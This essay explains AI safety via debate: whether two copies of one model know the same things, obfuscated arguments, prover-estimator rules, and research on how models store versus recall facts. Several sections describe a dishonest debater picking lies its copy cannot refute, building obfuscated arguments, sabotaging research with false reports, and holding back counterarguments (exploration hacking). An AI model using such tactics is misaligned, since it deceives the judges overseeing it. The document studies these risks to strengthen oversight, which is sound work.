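# Whether two instances of one AI model share the same knowledge in a debate

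## AI debate and what an instance of a model is

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a person or a weaker AI model judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) still count it among the main approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to AI systems more capable than the people supervising them.

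People can demonstrate some tasks for a machine to imitate. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge the result. Debate is meant for tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge unaided, where an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Another AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the critic needs a chance to answer that reply.

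### The debate game

The simplest version of the game goes as follows.

1. Two AI agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner. The instruction might be to choose the agent "who said the most useful true thing".
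5. One agent's win is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum, and each agent learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

The debate itself is a training device. Once training is over, a user can stop at step 2 and simply take the answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent resigns because it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska, and an agent that changes its argument loses. The judge therefore needs to hear only one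 line of argument out of a very large tree of possible ones. But the outcome depends on particular facts. If Bob had not thought of expedited passports, Alice would have won with an objection that has a good answer.

The approach depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim holds, they hope that at a Nash equilibrium (where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone) both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

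Part of their support for this comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number x, a total the judge cannot check. Alice has to state the count up to x and the count up to x/2, which gives a figure for each half of the range. If her total is false, the figure for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge can test. If x has n binary digits, there are up to 2ⁿ numbers to count, but the debate takes only about n rounds. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that optimal play before a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long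 it takes.

Bob has the harder role because in every round he must know which half contains the false figure, which requires the true count for at least one of them. The proof assumes he can find it, since it sets no limit on what the debaters can compute. Real debaters do have limits, and Li and colleagues credit Barnes (2020) with pointing out that two debaters of equal but limited computing power can both be unable to find the flaw in a false argument. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that no AI, however capable, is likely to solve the worst cases of such problems, and that when an AI does solve a problem, it has probably learned how from regularities in the cases it encounters.

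The 2018 experiment avoided the difficulty. Language models were then too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a lying player each named a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures. Both players saw the complete picture and chose their pixels by the same search procedure, so neither could lack a fact that the other had.

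### Equal strength from the same weights

Irving and colleagues write that debate relies on agents of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger agent may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. They thought equal strength would be easy to arrange, since "we can use the same weights for both agents via self play". Weights are the numbers inside a model that training sets, and every copy of the model has the same ones. Irving and colleagues also discuss the possible advantage of speaking first or second, and suggest addressing it with simultaneous statements, a second debate with the order reversed, or bonus points like those used in Go.

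Self-play means that a system learns a game by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did with Go, chess and shogi. The method is attractive for debate because the opponent improves as fast as the learner and nobody has to supply a suitable rival. OpenAI cautioned in its announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that self-play had worked well in practice for Go and other games but came with no theoretical guarantee. Debate also differs from these games because debaters draw on facts and reasoning that their opponent may not see, while two copies of AlphaZero both see the whole board. Irving and colleagues noted that neither debater can see the other's thoughts, so they suggested that the agents might share internal activations.

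Later papers also set up debate between copies of one model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes debate as training a model to beat a copy of itself before a human judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small language model in roughly this way, but with an AI judge, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, define a judge's accuracy by its verdicts on debates between copies of one model.

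What the same weights secure in such a match is easy to work out. Let two copies of a model defend answers A and B, under instructions that differ only in the answer, and let p be the chance that the judge picks A. A copy wins with chance p when it defends A and 1 − p when it defends B. If the copies swap sides and the results are averaged, each wins

(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

of the time. This is true whatever p is. Matched strength in this sense comes free with the copying, and it leaves open who wins on a given question from a given side. Debate in fact needs p to be lopsided, in favour of the truth. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued about short stories that the judge could not read, and AI judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time, against 48% without any debate. The copies were equals, and the one with the true answer usually won.

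Experiments of this kind give the debaters knowledge that the judge lacks. Irving told Quanta Magazine, in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that "the dimension along which the debaters know more" than the judge is an open question. A knowledge gap between the two debaters is harder to picture when both run on the same weights, and seeing how one could arise requires some understanding of how a language model works.

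### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A model answers questions the same way. *Transformers and Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin, gives the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a cue for the answer. The model adds "Charles", after which "Darwin" becomes the most probable next word.

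The model's weights and its context determine the probabilities. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) explains that the weights store the model's knowledge and do not change while the model is in use. The context is all the text available to the model at that moment: its instructions, the question, what others have said and whatever it has written so far, including any reasoning it wrote before answering.

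A model retrieves the knowledge stored in its weights only in response to its context. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, give the example of a model reading "Michael Jordan plays". The attention mechanism carries information about "Michael" forward to the position of "Jordan", where later processing combines the two names and retrieves from the weights the fact that this person plays basketball. Attention then carries that fact to the end of the phrase, where "basketball" becomes the likely next word. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's best, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. A different text sends different information through those links, so the model may retrieve a different fact.

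An instance is one run of a model, with its own prompt, context and random draws. Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance, to distinguish it from the hardware. One chip can serve many conversations at once, and successive parts of a single conversation can run in different cities, so counting chips is a poor way to count instances. Philosophers draw this distinction because they want to know which of these things, if any, might be a mind. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the machine. Debate only requires that Alice and Bob be two instances, even if one chip runs both.

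### What two debaters share

Alice and Bob have the same weights, so both have the same facts stored from training. Given identical contexts, they would also compute the same probabilities for the next token, apart from small rounding differences.

Small rounding differences can lead two runs of the same model to produce different text, even when the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing at random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test that used this setting and gave a large model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The test produced 80 different texts. All the runs matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The runs differed because servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the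 arithmetic rounds. Both birthplaces are correct, so the split reveals no difference in what the runs could recall. It does show how quickly two runs acquire different contexts, since each token a model generates becomes part of the context for the next.

In an actual debate, the contexts differ from the start. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters nearly identical prompts, but each prompt named a different answer to defend. Each debater saw a transcript with its own arguments placed first and had a scratchpad for reasoning, hidden from the other players.

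The debaters' jobs can differ too. In the 2018 game, neither agent has to lie, and both can argue for the same answer. Most later experiments have assigned the sides, as Khan and colleagues did. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried a version in which one debater argues for the answer the model would have chosen and the other has to oppose it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one instance propose a solution and another decide whether to agree with it. In the training plan of Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Alice breaks an argument into smaller claims and Bob estimates how probable each one is. A model may not be equally good at both jobs in a debate.

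Two instances of one model can produce different outputs for four reasons that matter in debate. Random draws can lead them into different reasoning from the same prompt. The wording of a prompt can change the probabilities from the first token onwards, and it affects how well debate works. For one pair of models, Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved the judge's score by 14.0 points under their usual prompt and by 7.3 under a simpler one. Other context, such as an opponent's speeches or an instance's own notes, gives the attention mechanism different text to process. Finally, a role, such as critic or defender of an assigned answer, changes what kind of text is likely to come next.

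None of this changes the weights. But a fact in the weights helps Bob only if he can recall it when he needs it to rebut Alice's lie. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) presents evidence that models store many facts they fail to recall directly, and that written reasoning recovers 40–65% of these. Alice may recall the rule about expedited passports while writing her notes, and Bob may not. Do the same weights give both debaters the same knowledge to use?

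## What the equal-knowledge assumption claims

Researchers who work on debate have often assumed, without writing it down, that two copies of a model know the same things. The assumption came up in June 2025, after *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented a new set of debate rules on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers. A reader asked what happens if only one debater knows where the flaw in an argument is. Irving answered that both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would, and that the theory needs "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant". Irving added that the paper did not state this because its authors had assumed it in their work for years.

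Written out in full, the argument from shared weights to reliable debate has three steps.

1. Alice and Bob run on the same weights, so they have the same capabilities.
2. They have the same capabilities, so they know the same things about the question.
3. They know the same things about the question, so Bob can refute any lie that Alice can tell.

Irving and colleagues (2018) asserted only the first step and pointed out a gap in the second. But their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, depends on something close to the conclusion.

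### Testing the steps

The first step is nearly right. Bob has the same weights as Alice, so he could do her job as well as she does. But his own job is to find the mistake in her argument, which may be much harder than building it.

The second step has a problem, which Irving and colleagues mention in a footnote. Limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information. A game has perfect information when every player can see everything that has happened so far, as in chess but not in poker. Debate is like chess in this respect, because both debaters see the question and every statement. But if one chess player has spent an hour on a line of play and found a winning sacrifice, that discovery works like a card the other player cannot see. Players with unlimited computing power would have no such hidden knowledge, since each would already have examined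 every line.

Private reasoning gives a language model the same kind of card. Suppose Alice chooses two very large primes in her notes and multiplies them. In her speech she gives only the product and falsely claims that it has no factor below a certain size. Bob can quickly establish that the number is not prime, but to refute her claim he needs one of the factors, and there is no known fast method for finding them, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob has the same weights, abilities and transcript as Alice, but only she has the factors in her context. He would win at once if he could read her notes. Alice would have the same advantage if she happened to recall a fact while writing her notes and Bob did not.

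Irving and colleagues hoped to close this gap by letting the debaters share activations. They expected sharing to make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". That qualification points to the problem with the third step, which is that a debater may know a claim is false but be unable to show a judge that it is.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model in which both debaters know everything about the world and the truth can still lose. In the model, the answer to a question depends on certain features of the world, and the debaters take turns revealing up to N features each to a judge. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, an honest debater can reveal them all and the judge gets the answer right. If it depends on more than N, the judge's error can be as large as the scale allows.

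Some questions are unfair to the honest debater. If the question is whether every condition on a long list holds, and they all do, the honest debater has to go through the whole list, while the liar only has to avoid helping. A liar can also stall by raising an apparent problem that has a fix. The honest debater then has to use a turn to explain the fix, or several if it is complicated, and the debate may end before the explanation is finished.

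Some knowledge may not fit into an argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano pointed out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check. Their confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. A model trained on a vast amount of text presumably has a good deal of this kind of knowledge, so Bob may share all of it with Alice and still have no argument that the judge can check.

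### Three readings of "equal"

The claim that Alice and Bob are equal can therefore mean any of three things.

- Matched strength: neither debater wins more often than the other once they have swapped sides and speaking order.
- Equal knowledge: whatever one debater can recall, recognise or derive about this question, under its own prompt, context and computing budget, the other can too.
- Refutability: for every lie that one debater can tell, the other has a reply that shows the judge, before the debate ends, that it is false.

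Matched strength is an average over many debates, and it does not imply equal knowledge of any one question. A historian and a geographer can tie on a quiz even if there is no question that both can answer. Two instances of one model do not specialize like this, but the result is similar if chance determines which of them recalls a given fact. Each wins half the time overall, but on a particular question one may lack the fact that matters, and their even record does not help the judge decide that question.

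Refutability can hold without equal knowledge, for example under cross-examination, a rule that Barnes and Christiano describe. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater at that moment. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know what has been said since. A liar who has left the details vague will tend to contradict the copy, and the opponent can point out the contradiction without knowing the true details.

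Some theoretical results also cover unequal debaters. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2023) designed rules under which the honest side can win in a number of computing steps that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. The dishonest side could then know a great deal that its opponent does not. However, the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that people can check, which takes more work than following a single line of argument.

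Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study a judge who can verify arguments but does not know how many each side has. In their example, two economists disagree about minimum wages. The first has 32 supporting historical cases and the second has eight, but each may submit only four. The judge can announce in advance a random ranking of every possible set of four cases, then favour whichever economist submits the higher-ranked set. Neither economist needs to know what the other has for this to work. The first economist can form 35,960 different sets and the second only 70, so the second would hold the top-ranked set about 0.2% of the time.

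Shared knowledge helps the judge in this model. When the debaters can see each other's available arguments, the judge's lowest achievable error falls much faster as the honest side's advantage in arguments grows. But the model doesn't allow false arguments, so it leaves out the kind of lie that people worry about most in debate.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the opposite case, Alice and Bob know exactly the same things, but the lie still goes unexposed. Barnes and Christiano encountered this case while running debates between people about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and that this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They call these obfuscated arguments.

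Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. An honest debater can use a standard test to show that it is not prime. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and therefore has none. One of the first two claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to be able to factor the number to say reliably which one. The dishonest debater does not know which one is false either.

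Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, since the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, and that a failure to find the error therefore means little. But they also give a general recipe. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks some statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts two things:

(1) A is true.
(2) If A is true, then F is true.

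If A is false, the first assertion is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one is wrong, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice then defends each assertion in the same way, with a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false. A judge who checks one at random will find it true more than 99.9% of the time.

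Bob knows that F is false, so he knows that Alice's argument contains an error. Reading all of her notes would not help him find it, because she did not need to know where the error was to build the argument. The equal-knowledge assumption therefore holds, but Bob still cannot refute the argument.

The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and there were already about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. On a single step, the two sides might disagree only about whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. They concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only what the debaters could verify with that power. That covers far fewer problems than the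 original PSPACE result suggested.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, a set of rules that Brown-Cohen and Irving presented in 2025, changes Bob's job to address this. Under the older rules, Bob chose which part of Alice's argument to attack, and he lost if he chose a sound part. Under the new rules, each round goes as follows.

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a small number of subclaims.
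2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round.

Alice earns points when Bob's probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next, or wrong according to the human judge in the last round, but only if she correctly predicted the direction of the error. She also gets a small initial reward that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

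Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she does the same thing in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Bob doesn't have to refute the argument as long as his probabilities are well calibrated, because Alice gains almost nothing from an error she can't find herself.

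Suppose a debate has d rounds, and let ρ (rho) measure how sensitive a claim is to errors in its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If she answers only a fraction c of questions correctly, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about c/ρᵈ⁺¹. Her best policy is therefore to answer correctly nearly always.

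The proof depends on Bob being able to consult Alice's strategy at every stage of his computation, which is a formal counterpart to running on the same weights. He can then produce probabilities that she cannot tell apart from the truth. He needs somewhat more computation than she does, and the amount rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it does not give a practical way to train him, because its procedure for constructing him would need access to the true answers.

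Alice's argument must also be what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims do not overturn the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority verdict can hold even if up to a sixth of all the studies are flawed. A mathematical proof, however, fails if one step is wrong. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the original definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.) If Alice has only an unstable argument, Bob can defeat it by giving low probabilities to many subclaims, whether or not it is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

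Barnes, commenting on the post, admired the theoretical work but did not think it solved the original examples. The problem posed in 2020 was how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and rules that reject both do not do that. I think this description is right, but the result still matters for safety because it removes the reward for a lie that nobody can locate. How much the rules reduce usefulness depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, which is an open question.

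### When the liar chooses the lie

Refutability concerns every lie, and an average over lies can hide the ones Bob is unlikely to refute. Suppose Alice has five possible lies, and Bob's chances of refuting them are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40. He refutes a randomly chosen lie about 81% of the time, but if Alice picks the last one, he refutes it only 40% of the time.

Alice and Bob are equally strong in the example. If they swapped places, he would have the same five lies and she would have the same trouble with the fifth. The honest side still loses more often than it wins.

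The example also shows how reliably Bob must refute lies. Assume that a lie wins unless it is refuted. If both copies answer honestly, each wins half the time. A copy that switches to a random lie wins only 19% of the time, but one that switches to the fifth lie wins 60% of the time. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium on this question only if Bob refutes every available lie at least half the time.

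The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits allowed for this kind of choice. For each picture, the liar could claim any of nine wrong digits, and Irving and colleagues counted the picture as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. The honest player's 88.9% is therefore a score against the best available lie. The successful lies were concentrated in a few pairs of digits, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. When the liar could adapt the lie during the game instead of committing to a digit in advance, the honest player's score fell to 74.4%.

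In that experiment, the researchers played out all nine games and then took the liar's best one. A language model would have to choose its lie beforehand, but it could try out each one in its notes and see what objections came to mind. Because Bob has the same weights as Alice, the objections that occur to her are probably a fair guide to the ones that will occur to him. The similarity that is supposed to protect the debate may therefore also make Bob easier to predict. Even if Alice spots the safest lie only half the time and otherwise picks at random, Bob's chance of refuting her falls from 81% to about 60%.

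Alice may not need a forecast. The method for building obfuscated arguments works even if she doesn't know where the error lies or what Bob can recall. Training rewards whatever wins, so it could also teach her to tell safe lies without her working out which lies are safe. If lies about obscure matters win more often than lies about familiar ones, she will learn to lie more about obscure matters.

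Self-play also pushes in the other direction, because it rewards Bob for each lie he exposes. It is hard to say in general which side learns faster. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so that the first to lie again wins. Training against a pool of opponents from earlier in training sometimes prevents such cycles. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current habits. Alice could then keep getting away with a lie only if Bob could not learn to answer it.

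### Which reading the theory needs

None of the main theoretical results requires the debaters to be equally strong. The 2018 PSPACE result needs refutability, and gets it by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computation. They then also have equal knowledge, at least on questions that computation can settle, because each can work out anything the other can. The 2023 rules secure refutability even when the honest debater is much weaker.

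Prover-estimator debate needs less than equal knowledge in one respect, because Bob may know things that Alice does not. An honest Alice with a stable argument can still earn her reward against a Bob of any size. But Bob must be able to draw on whatever Alice can use against him. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) accurately summarises the guarantee as a win for honest debaters with computing resources comparable to their opponents', but comparable resources are not enough if Alice has private notes. In the 2025 discussion, Irving advised letting Bob attend to Alice's thoughts or her context, as well as making the two models similar.

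Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give the fullest account of how debate might support a claim of safety. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In their sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research, inside a datacentre with no outside connection. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The case rests on four claims.

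1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers to at most a small fraction of questions.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate from drifting much higher.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The second claim needs refutability to hold on average. Buhl and colleagues, who have prover-estimator debate in mind, assume a protocol in which obfuscated arguments do not win and Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice. Safe lies are tolerable as long as they are rare and no single one does much damage. Since a dishonest agent could save its lies for the moments that matter most, they assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, and ask how many errors effective sabotage would take. This calculation works only if separate runs of the agent do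 not coordinate, and they note that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

The first claim also requires Bob to use what he knows, which none of the three readings covers. A model might hold back a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it, and training cannot reward a move the model never tries. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They want evidence that the debaters are not passing up winning strategies, and say nobody yet knows how to get it reliably.

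## What a model stores and what it can recall

Bob can use a fact against Alice only if he can recall it from the model's weights during the debate. Calderon and colleagues, in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of asking a model which band made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk. The answer is Oasis. A model that gets this wrong may never have stored the fact, or it may be able to say where Oasis first played but unable to name the band when given the club.

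### Four ways to have a fact

There are at least four senses in which a model, or an instance of it, can have this fact.

- Encoding: the model can reproduce the fact in at least one context that closely resembles its training text. Given a Wikipedia passage about Oasis that stops just before the name of the club, it fills in "the Boardwalk".
- Recall: an instance produces the stored fact in answer to a question, either directly or after written reasoning.
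- Recognition: an instance picks out or confirms the correct answer once someone has shown it, for example by choosing Oasis from a list of four bands.
- Derivation: an instance works the answer out from other things it has stored. It might recall that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands often played, and conclude that Oasis probably started there. This could succeed even if the weights did not hold the fact itself.

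"The model knows it" can be true in one of these senses and false in another. Suppose Alice claims that a band other than Oasis started out at the Boardwalk. If Bob can recall Oasis, he can correct her. If he can only recognise the answer, he needs someone to name Oasis first, and Alice has no reason to. If the fact is encoded but he can neither recall nor recognise it, it is as useless to him in the debate as a fact the model never learned.

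### Measuring storage and recall separately

A wrong answer on an ordinary quiz doesn't show whether a model lacks the fact or has stored it but can't recall it. Calderon and colleagues therefore tested each fact in several ways. They collected eight answers to every question and counted it as passed if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right.

1. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two tests that include the original passage. In one it completes the passage, and in the other it answers a question placed after it.
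2. A model knows a fact if it passes all four of the questions that come without the passage. Two of these start from one end of the fact and two from the other.

One success is enough to count a fact as encoded because a model is unlikely to produce an obscure name by luck in most of its answers. The standard for knowledge is higher because someone who knows a fact can normally use it however the question is asked. Calderon and colleagues turned off written reasoning for the encoding tests so that a model could not pass by deriving the answer. They ran the knowledge tests both with and without written reasoning.

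One test fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band formed in 1985. The model has to complete a passage that names three musicians from an earlier band, Friends Again, and stops at the words "along with bassist". The correct completion is Bobby Paterson. A direct question asks who the bassist was, and a reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again. In multiple-choice versions, the model picks from four names.

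The full test has ten questions on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues gave it to 13 models from OpenAI and Google and used another model to grade the more than four million answers. The results for two of the strongest models and one much smaller one follow.

| Share of facts | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and known directly | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
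| Encoded, known only with written reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Encoded, not known either way | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Not encoded, but known with written reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |

The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even with written reasoning. GPT-5, for example, could not directly recall 33.7% of the facts even though it had encoded them. With reasoning, it recalled about 64% of these, or 21.5% of all the facts. For all the models trained to reason, this share was between 40% and 65%.

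Larger models improve mainly by storing more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded and could not answer fell from 85% with one billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. Over the same range, the share that it had encoded but could not recall even with reasoning rose from 13% to 32%.

These figures probably overstate how often a strong model cannot recall a fact at all, because a fact counts as unknown if the model fails any one of the four questions. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40–50% of their unknown facts, and failed in both directions for another 15–30%. So a debater that "does not know" a fact in this sense can often still recall it when asked in the forward direction.

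The test also covers only single-step facts from an encyclopedia, most of them fairly prominent. A debate about whether software is safe, or whether a drug trial was sound, will depend on many things that no Wikipedia sentence states. Calderon and colleagues do not claim that the same percentages would apply to other kinds of text.

### Rare facts and reversed facts

Obscure facts are much harder for a model to recall than to store. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-read fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-read fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

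This matters for the worry that self-play could teach Alice to lie about obscure subjects. She can say something false about such a subject without knowing the truth, and Bob is less likely to recall the fact that would expose her. Written reasoning helps him most in these cases. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, though a gap of 12.5 points between the two remained.

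*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported the trouble with reverse questions earlier. When asked who the parents of 1,000 celebrities were, GPT-4 named a parent 79% of the time. It could say, for instance, that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parents' names and asked for the famous child, it succeeded in only 33% of cases, even with ten attempts at each.

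Celebrities' names appear in many more texts than their parents' names do, so this result alone does not show that the order of the names causes the failure. Berglund and colleagues therefore trained models on invented facts, for example, that Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest version of GPT-3 could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time. When the sentences put the name first, it never could, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

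The reversal curse affects only facts that an instance has to retrieve from its weights. A model that has just read "A is B" in its context can readily infer that B is A, so once somebody has stated a fact in the debate transcript, either debater can use it in either direction.

It is also much milder for real facts in recent models, perhaps because their training text states many facts in both orders. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. Written reasoning narrowed this gap from nine points to two. In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in one.

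In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse in small models by having them fill in hidden parts of a sentence. These methods worked only if the model practised predicting the name from the description; without that practice, accuracy on reverse questions fell to zero. They also compared the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and found that a fact and its reverse lay far apart. They infer that the model stores each direction as a separate entry. If so, a reverse question may fail because the model has no entry for that direction.

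The multiple-choice results do not settle this. When Oasis is one of the options, a model needs only the forward entry to answer, because it can start from Oasis, recall where the band first played, and match that to the club in the question. A model that reasons in writing could do the same by listing bands from the right city and checking each one.

A debater who has to refute a lie may have a similar workaround when they can't recall the right answer. If Alice names the wrong band, Bob can use that name to try to recall where the band started. He may then be able to show that she is wrong without thinking of Oasis. But if she claims only that no famous band started there, Bob has no name to work from.

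### Answers that a model ranks first and never gives

All of these tests judge a model by the text it produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether its internal computations contain knowledge that never reaches the text. They needed a definition of knowledge that applies to both, and chose one based on ranking. Take a question and a set of plausible answers, some correct and some not. Use the model in some way to give each answer a score, then pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The degree of knowledge is

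K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

If K = 1, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one.

Gekhman and colleagues give the example of asking which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are both acceptable answers, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The set also has four incorrect answers, and pairing each acceptable answer with each incorrect one gives eight pairs. The researchers scored the answers for one model, Gemma 2 9B, in three ways.

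- By how likely the model was to produce each answer. "BMW" had a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, which gives K = 3/8.
- By how likely the model was to say "true" when asked whether each answer was correct. This gives K = 5/8.
- By a probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict from a model's activations whether an answer is correct. It ranked both correct answers above all the others, so K = 1.

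Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, recordings and authors. They used three models with seven to nine billion weights, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. They trained the probes on separate questions. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

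For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it. That figure fell to 7.2% when the test also required the model to have given the correct answer a probability below 1%. Running Bob repeatedly would be very unlikely to recover such facts.

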